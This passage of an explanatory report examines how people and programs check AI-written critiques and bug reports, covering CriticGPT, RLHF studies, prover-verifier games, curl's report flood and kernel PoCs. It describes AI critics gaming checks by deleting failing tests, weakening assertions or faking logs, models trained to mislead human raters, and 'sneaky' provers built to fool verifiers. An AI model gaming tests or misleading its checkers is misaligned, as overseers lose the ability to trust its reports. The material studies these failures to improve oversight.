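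| The agent deletes the failing test | Fewer tests than before | The critic removes a control run that contradicted it. |
| The reviewer rejects the claim | Missing approval | A second model finds the evidence irrelevant. |

In the scenarios with the fake command and the deleted test, the gate blocked the claim even though the reviewer had approved it. A program that counts tests will detect a missing one even if the reviewer doesn't check for it.

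The clean result is weak evidence of how Assay would hold up against a critic that searches for gaps. Tiwari and colleagues wrote both the checks and the scenarios, and they recommend independent attacks. Even if the nine cheats were a random sample, blocking all nine would be compatible with up to about 28% of cheats getting through. Tiwari and colleagues also stress that the gate checks whether evidence is plausible, not whether it is sufficient. Evidence from running a real test tool on an irrelevant test would look plausible.

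Judging relevance usually takes a person or a model. In *Proof, not prose*, Park (2025) used a person at first. He asked a coding agent to write PoCs for vulnerabilities in smart contracts, programs that manage money on a blockchain, and had a human reviewer look for cheating. Some PoCs quietly gave the attacker special privileges or created money out of nothing. Others weakened the assertion to require only that the attacker's profit be at least zero, so an attack that stole nothing counted as a success. People spotted these tricks quickly but couldn't keep up with hundreds of reports.

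Park therefore replaced the reviewer with a model evaluator, GPT-5 by default, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the PoCs. A separate step first rejected reports that did not involve stealing funds. Another program ran each PoC, and the evaluator accepted it or sent it back with reasons. The evaluator kept no memory of earlier rounds, so that its previous opinions wouldn't influence it.

The system produced PoCs for 12 of 25 critical findings in public audits. It produced five at the first attempt and seven after one round of feedback. All 12 worked on the faulty code and failed on the repaired code. The system had filtered out the other 13 findings because they did not involve theft, and Park confirmed this by hand.

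But auditors had already confirmed the findings, so the experiment shows how the evaluator handles true reports and leaves $b$ unknown. The feedback that helped seven PoCs pass could also help a critic with a false claim, since each rejection gives the evaluator's reason. Measuring $b$ requires false reports, like those Zhao and colleagues gave AnyPoC.

A model whose only task is to refute claims may do better than no validator, but not necessarily by much. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a bug-hunting system whose builders added a bot to disprove findings, which cut false positives from 80% to 60%. If those percentages are shares of the reported findings, the bot passed true findings about 2.7 times as often as false ones. In the example with 1,000 claims, the validator passed true claims seven times as often as false ones, and most of what it accepted was still false. Cloudflare, an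 internet infrastructure company, recommends preventing the validator from filing its own findings, which keeps finding faults separate from judging them.

Adding more models helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight model judges. If the judges erred independently and each accepted half of the wrong answers, only about 14% of those answers would fool six or more. Tiwari and colleagues warn especially about using two models from the same provider. Park paired models from different companies, which may reduce the overlap in their mistakes, but his experiment didn't measure that overlap.

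A majority vote can even slightly lower the share of accepted claims that are true. Suppose each judge accepts a true claim 90% of the time. A fifth of false claims look convincing, and each judge accepts these 80% of the time but never accepts the others. One judge then accepts 16% of all false claims, and a majority of three accepts 17.9%. Acceptance of true claims rises proportionally less, from 90% to 97.2%. If 5% of all claims are true ($p = 0.05$), the share of accepted claims that are true falls from 22.8% to 22.2%, with three times as many judgments. Iyengar found that real judges met the condition for such a loss on one set of mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

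Critiques of experiments will probably depend on model validators more than bug reports do, because a fixed program can rarely determine whether a comparison was fair or a measure suitable. A program can still handle the mechanical part, such as logging the files, the matching lines and the number of attempts for the data overlap. The model then has to judge only whether the matches are real sentences and whether they affect the reported accuracy, which gives the critic fewer ways to mislead it.

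## Critiques shaped to persuade the person who checks them

A critique that passes the validator still has to convince the person who checks it. RLAC's critic learned from a program's verdicts, but developers also train critics on people's ratings or keep using whichever critic their reviewers like best. Either way, the critic writes more of what people approve of.

### How approval favours convincing mistakes

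In this constructed example, a critic reviews difficult targets, and only 10% of its critiques are right. Another 80% are wrong and thinly argued. The remaining 10% are wrong too, but they come with a script and a log that looks genuine. Raters approve 80% of the right critiques and 20% of the thin ones. They don't run the scripts, so they also approve 80% of the wrong critiques that have a log. After each round of training, the critic writes each kind in proportion to how many of them the raters approved:

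$$\text{new share} = \text{old share} \times \frac{\text{approval rate of that kind}}{\text{average approval rate}}.$$

| Rounds of training | Right | Wrong and thin | Wrong with a log | Share of wrong critiques that raters approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 27% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 47% | 6% | 47% | 73% |

Training raises the share of correct critiques from 10% to 47%. But the share of wrong critiques that the raters approve also rises, from 27% to 73%, although their standards have not changed. This happens because the critic has mostly stopped making mistakes the raters can recognise and makes more of the ones they can't. If the raters had run the scripts, and so approved only 20% of all wrong critiques, 88% of the critiques would be correct after three rounds.

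Critiques can end up shaped to persuade the person who checks them without any intent, or even training. This can happen if a critic drafts twenty critiques and a program submits the one that people are most likely to approve.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, use three measures of a model's output to describe the problem. $R^*$ is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if not. $R^{\text{human}}$ is 1 if a person with limited time judges it correct. $R^{\text{train}}$ is the score that training maximises, usually an automatic imitation of people's judgments. If people overlook some kind of error, $R^{\text{train}}$ probably won't penalise it either. The model can then raise both $R^{\text{human}}$ and $R^{\text{train}}$ without becoming correct more often.

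### What CriticGPT's raters preferred

CriticGPT, from 2024, is far behind current models, but McAleese and colleagues documented in detail how they trained it on human ratings. A contractor planted a bug in a program, then compared four critiques of the program. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth came from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it mentioned the planted bug, missed a serious problem, invented a problem or contained a nitpick. The reward model used to train the critic learned to predict the overall ratings. The critiques were prose, so the critic never had to demonstrate a bug by running code.

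Knowing about one real bug made raters more consistent in the study by McAleese and colleagues. They agreed much more on whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than on whether it invented a problem, and they often disagreed about which critique of unmodified code was better. Critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse, though GPT-4 judged that result. People who rate critiques of real experiments usually won't have a known bug to check against either.

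Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, compared with 63% on code with naturally occurring errors. The contractors who wrote the human critiques had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each critique and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues think these critiques did worse mainly because they contained fewer comments, and secondarily because the contractors lacked specialist knowledge or the bugs were hard. The preference for CriticGPT therefore partly reflects the number of comments it made. CriticGPT also invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT.

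CriticGPT reviewed a program that was supposed to open files only inside the folder `/safedir`. The program checked whether a file's full path began with `/safedir`, and CriticGPT correctly objected that a folder with a similar name would pass, which anyone could confirm in seconds with a file in `/safedir2`. But CriticGPT also objected that the program opened files only for reading, and warned that this might create vulnerabilities. McAleese and colleagues concede that it overstated the severity of its other complaints about this program.

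To control how many complaints a critique contains, they used a search method called Force Sampling Beam Search. It makes the critic quote a passage of the code and comment on it, and samples four versions. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes the critic extend each with another quoted passage, and continues for four rounds. This produces 4 critiques in the first round and 8 in each of the other three, or 28 in all. The search submits the critique with the highest value of

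$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which report more real bugs but also more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues tried four values, which produced critiques averaging two to five quoted passages. A team can use the method to choose this balance without retraining the critic, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance was best. The search also selects again for raters' approval, since the reward model predicts what raters will like.

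Some contractors worked in teams with CriticGPT, editing its draft critiques. They often deleted some comments and left others unchanged, but seldom added any. The resulting critiques covered more of the serious problems than those people wrote alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. Compared with critiques people wrote alone, raters preferred the teams' critiques 60.4% of the time and CriticGPT's own 62.8% of the time. The difference could be chance, but raters seem to have given the teams little credit for removing false claims.

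Another result may overstate how well the critic performs. McAleese and colleagues took ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated as flawless and asked people to review the cases in which CriticGPT flagged a problem. The reviewers saw the critiques and agreed in 24% of these cases that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of answers that a first had called flawless. But the first test included only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Some reviewers may also have accepted persuasive but wrong objections.

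McAleese and colleagues ran one experiment in which official tests determined which answer was correct. They gave contractors two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run code. The critiques helped only slightly, and the effect was not statistically significant.

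The critic in this test was an early version without the search, and it produced only one critique per solution. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, and they suspect that a single critique was not enough to find the bugs in them. A stronger critic might have done better, and so might one that attached an input on which the wrong solution failed, if the contractors could run it.

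### Answers that misled people after training

Wen and colleagues measured whether training a model on a stand-in for human approval makes its mistakes harder to notice. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on people's judgments or on a cheaper imitation of them. They trained models to answer questions and write programs, not to write critiques, so their results are only indirect evidence about critiques.

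For the question-answering task, a model based on Llama-2-7B read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. One version was trained with a reward model that predicted how people would judge such arguments, and the other with one that predicted people's general preferences between chatbot replies. Then 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with access to the passage.

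For the programming task, a version of Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote solutions to contest-style problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. In a pilot study, the students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so during training Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests. This reward's correlation with the students' judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between the students themselves.

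Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the two versions of the question task and by 14.3 on programming, but accuracy barely improved. The last two columns of the table cover only items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Wrong judgments before training | Wrong judgments after training | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
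| Questions, reward from judgments of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, people did worse than chance. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the evaluators earned more for correct judgments, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nine of the ten students made more errors on the trained model's programs, but with so few people the statistical evidence is borderline ($p = 0.049$).

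The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, while the untrained model's typically failed the first. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's, but it passed every test the student tried. It was also harder to read, with complex nested loops and no helper functions, so the student had to rely on their own tests.

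This is direct evidence that people can misjudge code even when they run it. The students at least chose their own tests, while the checker of an executable critique gets the test from the critic. If checkers always rerun the attached script and look for a failure, a critic can learn to pass that check more easily than a model can learn to pass tests that students haven't written yet.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that these results come from a realistic training process. They found that the reward models in the question task never saw the passage, so these models could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 89% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to choose the right answer.

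Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using full passages for both models, a newer Llama model and prompts that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they retrained nothing for the programming task, where they found a milder form of the problem. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read.

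The original percentages are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary training does, but they still show how badly people can judge the outputs of a model that was rewarded for looking right. A critic could face similar incentives in practice. A rater who approves critiques without running their scripts can't judge their correctness any better than a reward model that was not given the passage, and a critic that can't open the team's training file has as little chance of being right as a model that was not given the story.

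### What makes evidence look convincing

Four features of an executable critique could persuade a checker without making the claim more likely to be true. The examples in the table extend the data-overlap critique.

| Feature | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The critic adds nine other objections to the overlap claim. | The checker has less time for each one, and finding one that is right may lend credit to the rest. |
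| Confident detail | "312 of 2,000 items, or 15.6%" | An invented number can be as exact as a measured one. |
| Red test result | The test program prints "1 failed" in red. | An irrelevant failure produces the same colour and the same words. |
| Familiar log format | The output looks like an ordinary Python error. | A model can copy the layout without running anything. |

The best recent evidence on length comes from political conversations. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it in writing with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. A further study found that Claude Opus 4.6 raised charitable donations more than three times as much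 as professional fundraisers did.

Hackenburg and colleagues then restricted the models to messages about as long and as slow as the debaters'. The number of fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and the models' lead over debaters who had practised against them disappeared. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of fact-checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. People also seemed largely unable to recognise inaccurate claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly people felt that their partner had made things up.

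These findings apply most directly to the prose around the evidence, and to checkers who read a critique without running anything. Hackenburg and colleagues studied opinions on public policy, which no script could settle, whereas a checker can run one comparison to find out whether the two data files share 312 items. Their participants had no particular reason to look for errors, and unlike in debate experiments, no opponent answered the persuader's claims. The restriction also changed length, speed and the number of claims at the same time, so it can't show how much the claims alone contributed.

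In one example, a model trained by Wen and colleagues invented economic statistics to support a wrong answer, and the evaluator said the statement and the statistics showed the answer was correct. The untrained model also invented evidence, but people found it less convincing because some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. The false reports to curl used the same kind of confident detail, though the maintainers eventually rejected them.

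A very small experiment suggests that reading the same AI critique may make people's judgments more similar. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a submission to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and then rated the submission 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings can't establish an effect, and the critique wasn't executable. But if the pattern holds, agreement among checkers who read the same critique would be weaker evidence than it seems.

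No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people to judge critiques while varying whether the attached test is valid. No one seems to have measured how much a red test result or a familiar log format adds to a checker's trust. Both effects are plausible, but their size is unknown.

Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could take critiques they know to be false and randomly attach nothing, an invented log, or a test that fails for an unrelated reason. They could do the same with true critiques, adding a valid test as a fourth option. Suppose checkers accept 30% of the false critiques with nothing attached and 45% of those with an irrelevant failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 163 independent judgments in each of these two groups. At ten minutes each, these judgments would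 take about 54 hours, compared with the 150 hours of human evaluation that Wen and colleagues collected.

### Training critiques to be easier to check

Training can also make a model's work easier to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model from the GPT-4 family, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They wanted two properties:

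- Completeness means that a helpful prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution.

Neither property holds perfectly for language models, so the researchers tried to approximate both. They used grade-school maths problems with known answers. In each round, the verifier first learned to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover's prompt then told it to be either helpful or "sneaky". In both roles it earned a reward for convincing the verifier, but a helpful prover's solution had to be correct and a sneaky prover's had to be wrong. The next verifier also trained on these solutions, so it learned from the mistakes that had fooled the previous one.

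Later verifiers were harder to fool. People also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as training progressed. In the main study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments, with 45 seconds to judge each solution. By the end of training, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. When Kirchner and colleagues instead rewarded a prover only for correct answers, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately.

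The helpful prover was easier to check but solved fewer problems than the one that learned only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax", though they think a second model could reduce it by rewriting the first model's reasoning into a clear solution. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the two models were equally large, the verifier did not get harder to fool from one round to the next.

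Kirchner and colleagues also tested what happens when a prover is rewarded only for convincing the verifier. In the early rounds, they let training continue until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. They then added its mistakes to the verifier's training data and started again. Over the rounds, the prover generally needed longer to fool the verifier, but people did not become significantly better at judging its solutions. That last result is shaky because it comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order and may have learned or grown tired. The finding that later sneaky solutions were harder for people to judge comes from the same pilot.

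Kirchner and colleagues tested short maths solutions, not programs or critiques. A critic trained the same way might write shorter scripts, which would help a checker notice a loader that turns test items into empty strings. But a checker can't tell from a clear script whether a log came from a real run, so the harness would still have to capture the output.

The method also needs targets with known faults. For software, people can plant bugs, as CriticGPT's contractors did. For experiments, they could copy 312 test items into a clean training file, reward the helpful critic for demonstrating the overlap, and reward the sneaky critic for a convincing demonstration of a fault that isn't there. The sneaky critic's work could then help train checkers as well as verifiers. But planted faults cover only the kinds of mistake people thought of. If a helpful critic found a real fault that nobody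 had planted, the training would count it as a false alarm and teach the critic to stop reporting such faults.

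## What checking the evidence costs people

A short, clear script saves the checker some time, but reading it is only one part of the check. The table splits the check of the data-overlap critique into five parts, with times in minutes that are invented for illustration.

| Part | What the checker does | Minutes | What a machine can take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the claim | Finds out that 312 test items are supposed to be in the training data, and why that matters | 3 | Grouping duplicate critiques and cutting repetition |
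| Understanding the test | Works out what the loader and the comparison do | 8 | Listing the files the script opens and the lines it matches |
| Reproducing the environment | Finds the right versions of both data files and the libraries | 15 | Nearly everything, if the critic supplies a container |
| Running the test | Starts the script and waits | 2 | Everything |
| Judging relevance | Decides whether the matches are real sentences and affect the reported accuracy | 9 | Control runs, and flagging oddities such as blank matches |

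The whole check takes 37 minutes. If a machine did all the setup and running, the checker would still need 20 minutes, so one person could check almost twice as many critiques in the same time. A model can also summarise the claim or explain the script, but its summary or explanation may also be wrong.

Reproducing the environment is often the hardest part of a check to do by hand. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported that a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone who uploads a file with curl. The attack works only if the upload is about the right size, the computer has the right type of processor, and memory is used in a certain pattern, which differs between versions of Linux. According to Stenberg, the report came with a reproducible Docker image (a ready-made container), and the curl team confirmed the fault within hours. Without the image, the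 team would have had to recreate those conditions first.

Automated checking saves people the most time when the tests exist before a claim is submitted. When someone proposes a change to curl's code, about 200 automatic jobs build and test it, and Stenberg says that people don't need to spend time on it until those jobs pass. For a newly reported vulnerability, no such tests exist in advance.

A checker can stop as soon as one part of the check fails, so the time a false critique takes depends on how late its flaw shows. A report with nothing to run may take three minutes, while one that shows an irrelevant failure may pass every part but the last and take nearly as long as a true report. In 2024, before false AI reports were at their worst, Stenberg found that the poorest reports took a few minutes to dismiss, but a long, good-looking one could take a long time to debunk. He warned that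 too many such reports could bring other work on curl to a halt.

### curl's record from 2019 to 2026

curl's bug bounty received 477 reports in its first five and a half years. Of these, 15.4% described real vulnerabilities, 19.4% described ordinary bugs and 65.3% described neither. By July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, and about 20% of all submissions were AI slop, as Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, reported.

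The curl security team had seven members. Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four of them 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. If one report in twenty is genuine, the team spends 30 to 240 person-hours for each real vulnerability. At the earlier rate of 15.4%, the same effort per report would have come to 10 to 78 person-hours. The upper figures are probably too high, since the team could dismiss the worst reports quickly. But Stenberg also noted that some members might have only three hours a week for curl, so one convincing false report could take up all of that time. Eight reports had arrived in the week before he wrote this.

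In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the programme would stop on 31 January 2026. The programme had paid over $100,000 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, but Stenberg wanted to remove the incentive to submit invented reports. He decided against charging reporters a fee, partly because international payments and refunds would create more work. HackerOne's figures suggested that curl was unusual, since other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had not seen a meaningful rise in reports.

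The project moved its reporting to GitHub, found that unsatisfactory and returned to HackerOne in March 2026. According to Stenberg, the reports were different from then on. In April they arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16% described real vulnerabilities. By late May the project was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In a later post, Stenberg wrote that false reports had practically disappeared since the spring and that the team now faced the harder problem of "high volume, high quality". All of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent, and many came with good reproducers (scripts or programs that trigger the fault).

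Stenberg's figures can't separate the effect of the reproducers from the effects of several other things that changed at about the same time. The bounty had ended, which probably discouraged people who were guessing for money, and the models had improved.

About 15 to 16% of the good reports described vulnerabilities, although more of the rest identified a real bug than before. A reproducer can show what curl does, but the team still has to decide whether that behaviour breaches a requirement that matters. Anthropic's model Mythos scanned curl in May 2026 and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Members of the curl team spent several hours checking the list and accepted one. Three of the others described behaviour that the documentation already mentioned, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

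Stenberg describes another kind of report that is true but hardly matters. AI models try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens. Often no real application would use the combination, or the problem would occur every time, so a developer would notice it at once. The project can't ignore all minor vulnerabilities, because someone who disagrees can appeal and have another organisation issue an official identifier.

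Each confirmed vulnerability creates more work. The team writes a repair, finds out which version introduced the fault, agrees on its severity with the reporter and publishes an advisory. In late May, with about half the time to the next release left, twelve vulnerabilities had reached this stage. In early 2025, two reports a week at a 5% success rate would have produced one vulnerability every ten weeks. Seven reports a week at 15% produce about one a week. Better evidence had reduced the work of finding out which reports were true, but the work of dealing with true ones had risen about tenfold. In April, Stenberg told readers that he spent hours a day on the reports (quoted in Willison, 2026). In May he wrote that he might have to reduce his working hours.

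Next, the team stopped accepting reports for a month. Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that it would not handle any vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August. He later called the break "possibly our best project decision in a long while" in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). The team had feared a flood when it reopened, but it received only seven reports in the first week, one of them a new vulnerability of low severity, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. Seven a week is roughly the rate of late May, so there was no sign of a month's backlog. The relief did not last, as Stenberg counted 22 vulnerabilities awaiting the release of 14 October, including the one with the Docker image.

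From 26 October 2026, the project wants people to report faults of low or medium severity in public. Over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. Stenberg concedes that the change does not reduce the work per report and that it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a fault. He hopes more people will share the work, for example by commenting on whether a report describes a vulnerability.

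His advice to reporters shows where the team's time goes. He asks for an opening paragraph written by a person, because AI reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves. He also asks for a self-contained reproducer, which the team must otherwise write. It also helps to suggest a repair, even if it is only 80% right, and to identify the earliest version that has the fault. A machine can do much of this before a report reaches anyone. Git, which stores curl's history, can find the version that introduced a fault by repeatedly halving a range of versions and running the reproducer on the middle one each time. For 1,000 versions, this takes about ten runs.

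### How kernel maintainers received PoCs

Linux kernel maintainers receive far more reports than they answer. Wu and colleagues posted the 49 PoCs that matched Sashiko's reviews to the mailing-list threads about the reviewed changes. Maintainers replied to 35 and confirmed 34. They did not accept the other because it caused the crash by brute force and so had little practical use.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues collected a month of text-only emails from Sashiko and a month of emails from Syzbot, which reports crashes found by automated testing. They drew 100 emails from each set, spread evenly across the parts of the kernel, repeated this ten times and averaged the results. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

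| Source of the report | Maintainers replied | Maintainers confirmed the bug | Confirmed share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sashiko, text only | 21.2% | 9.3% | 44% |
| Syzbot | 19.5% | 16.4% | 84% |
| ReproCue's PoCs | 71.4% | 69.4% | 97% |

The comparison between 9.3% and 69.4% is not controlled, so it does not isolate the effect of adding a PoC. For the second group, Wu and colleagues sent only claims that ReproCue had already reproduced. This excluded the other 51 reviews, which include any false ones and those that were too hard to reproduce. Sashiko's emails had no such filter. Reproduced claims should have a higher confirmation rate than unfiltered ones even if a PoC had no effect on the maintainers.

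To allow for the filter, one can count all 100 reviews and treat the 51 unsent ones as unconfirmed. The rate is then 34%, still more than three times Sashiko's 9.3%. But the groups also differ in other ways. Researchers who post a PoC to an existing thread may get more attention than an automated system, and a second message about the same bug may remind a maintainer to answer the first.

Syzbot's result is also evidence against attributing the effect to the PoC alone. Its reports start from real crashes, yet maintainers answered them no more often than they answered Sashiko's text. Maintainers did confirm a much larger share of the Syzbot reports they answered. A real crash may therefore make a report easier to confirm without making anyone more likely to open it. ReproCue's reports also explained the cause of the crash, which could have helped, but the study can't show this.

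The 9.3% also doesn't measure how often Sashiko is right, because nearly four in five of its emails got no reply. Wu and colleagues cite a separate evaluation that found 16 incorrect reviews in 48 threads, so a large share of the unanswered reviews may have been correct. A maintainer with too little time saves hours by ignoring text-only reviews instead of checking them, but misses bugs as a result.

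A fair test would have the same people send all 49 reproduced claims to maintainers, with the PoC attached to a random half. The difference in confirmations between the two halves would show what the PoC added. If maintainers also recorded their time, the test would show how much time a PoC saves them. Wu and colleagues offer only one example of time saved. A disputed thread took about 50 hours to get from the text review to the developer's acknowledgement, while ReproCue took about an hour to produce a PoC for the same bug. But the 50 hours include nights and other work, so nobody knows how much of that time people spent on the dispute.

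With the cheaper of the two language models tested, ReproCue ran for an average of 72.8 minutes per review and cost an average of 21 cents in model fees. Including failed attempts, each PoC that matched its claim took about two and a half hours and cost about 43 cents. Failed attempts took longer than successful ones (82.6 minutes versus 62.7), so a time limit could save some money but might lose a few valid PoCs.

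### The cost of each valid finding

A critic that is cheap to run can still take up a lot of people's time if they have to sort through its mistakes. Zhao and colleagues ran plain Claude Code twice on each of their 192 bug reports, half of them true, so that it would cost nearly as much as one run of their own system, AnyPoC. The times in the table are based on the assumption that a person needs 20 minutes for every PoC, valid or not.

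| | Claude Code, run twice | AnyPoC with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees per report | $4.67 | $5.02 |
| PoCs for people to check | 366 | 82 |
| Reports with a valid PoC | 56 | 62 |
| PoCs to check per valid finding | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Checking time per valid finding | 131 minutes | 26 minutes |

Model fees come to about $16 per valid finding for both plain Claude Code and AnyPoC. If a checker's time costs $60 an hour, checking adds another $131 per valid finding for Claude Code and $26 for AnyPoC. The second run of Claude Code added valid PoCs for 13 more reports, but it also gave people another 180 PoCs to check.

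The 20 minutes per PoC is an assumption, because Zhao and colleagues counted PoCs, not the time spent on them. If every PoC takes equally long to check, the ratio stays at about five to one whatever that time is. The ratio would shrink if people could dismiss Claude Code's bad PoCs much faster. To match AnyPoC's 26 minutes per finding, they would have to check Claude Code's PoCs in about four minutes each, which is barely enough time to read one. A checker could also skip the second PoC for a report whenever the first was valid, which would lower Claude Code's 131 minutes to about 115.

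Real workloads are likely to be worse than this test, in which half the reports were true. In the bug hunt that supplied the model-written reports, only 48 of the first 1,214 (about 4%) were true. If each agent ran once per report and accepted true and false reports at the same rates as in the test, plain Claude Code would leave about 1,160 PoCs, of which 21 or 22 would be valid, and the checker would spend about 18 hours per valid finding. AnyPoC would leave about 204, of which 31 would be valid, and the checker would spend a little over two hours per valid finding. Both times are much longer than in the test because nearly all the reports are false.

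Over the whole bug hunt, three of the researchers reviewed AnyPoC's output for roughly 2,700 reports and identified 121 new bugs. Developers had confirmed 108 of them and fixed 92. If people had spent 20 minutes on each of the 2,700 reports, the work would have taken 900 hours, or more than seven hours per new bug. Zhao and colleagues contrast their effort with Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities, in which six security companies triaged 1,900 potential findings and 97 fixes followed. This contrast can't show how much work AnyPoC saved, because it compares a number of people with a number of companies, and security vulnerabilities may take more work to assess than ordinary bugs.

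Developers added 46 of the PoCs to their projects' official tests, where they will catch the same bug if it returns. A valid PoC may therefore save a team the time of writing a test, while checking an invalid one leaves the team with nothing it can reuse.

### False alarms and missed faults

A team can reduce the work of checking by telling its critic to report less, but the critic will then miss more faults. Trębacz and colleagues faced this choice with OpenAI's code reviewer, which they could instruct to report only the most critical problems or to share as many findings as possible. The first instruction gives higher precision (the share of findings that are correct), and the second gives higher recall (the share of real faults that the critic finds).

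Their formula for the value of a finding, $p\,s - h - (1-p)\,f$, shows where to draw the line. It is positive when

$$p > \frac{h + f}{s + f}.$$

Suppose catching a minor fault now saves the team an hour later ($s$), a check takes 37 minutes ($h$) and a false alarm does damage worth another 10 minutes ($f$), for instance by making people trust the critic less. The critic should then stay silent unless the chance that its finding is correct ($p$) is at least 67%. If machines cut the check to 20 minutes, the threshold drops to 43%. For a fault that would take up a 40-hour week, the same cut lowers the threshold from about 2% to about 1%.

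Easier checks therefore save time and make it worthwhile for the critic to raise objections it is less sure of, so it misses fewer faults. The formula also explains why a correct comment can be unwelcome. When $s$ is close to zero, as with a spelling mistake in a private notebook, the comment isn't worth the time it takes to read.

Trębacz and colleagues prioritised precision and accepted somewhat lower recall. They argue that people stop using a slow or noisy defence, however good it is in principle. But they let the automatic checks they use to train code-writing models be oversensitive, because a false alarm there wastes no developer's time.

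In use, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The share was 46% on code that OpenAI's Codex agent had written entirely by itself in the cloud. These figures only approximate the share of comments that were correct. An author may ignore a correct comment for lack of time, or follow a wrong one because it sounds right or is quicker to follow than to dispute.

The figures also don't cover faults that the reviewer never mentioned. Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on problems that people had already confirmed, most of which were presumably visible enough for an earlier reviewer to catch. Even with a small computing budget, the reviewer found a large share of these. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms, so extra machine time can replace some of the checkers' time. But people would have to check any new findings before counting them as correct,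 and a clean review may lead a team to stop looking, which the researchers call a serious risk of overreliance.

The formula treats each finding separately, which works only if the checker has time for all of them. Someone with ten hours a week can check 30 critiques at 20 minutes each. If 100 critiques a week clear the threshold, 70 go unchecked, so the checker should start with those that have the highest expected saving per minute of checking. A doubtful claim about a serious fault may then be checked before a minor fault with a perfect reproducer.

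### When a check takes GPU hours

Running the test was the cheapest part of the check in the data-overlap example, but it can be the most expensive part when someone has to repeat an experiment on graphics processors (GPUs). Suppose training the team's classifier takes six hours on one GPU, at $3 an hour. To find out whether memorisation inflated the reported accuracy, the team might train it five times with the 312 shared items and five times without them. The ten runs would cost $180, about as much as two hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. If each run instead needs 64 GPUs for a day, one run costs about $4,600 and all ten about $46,000.

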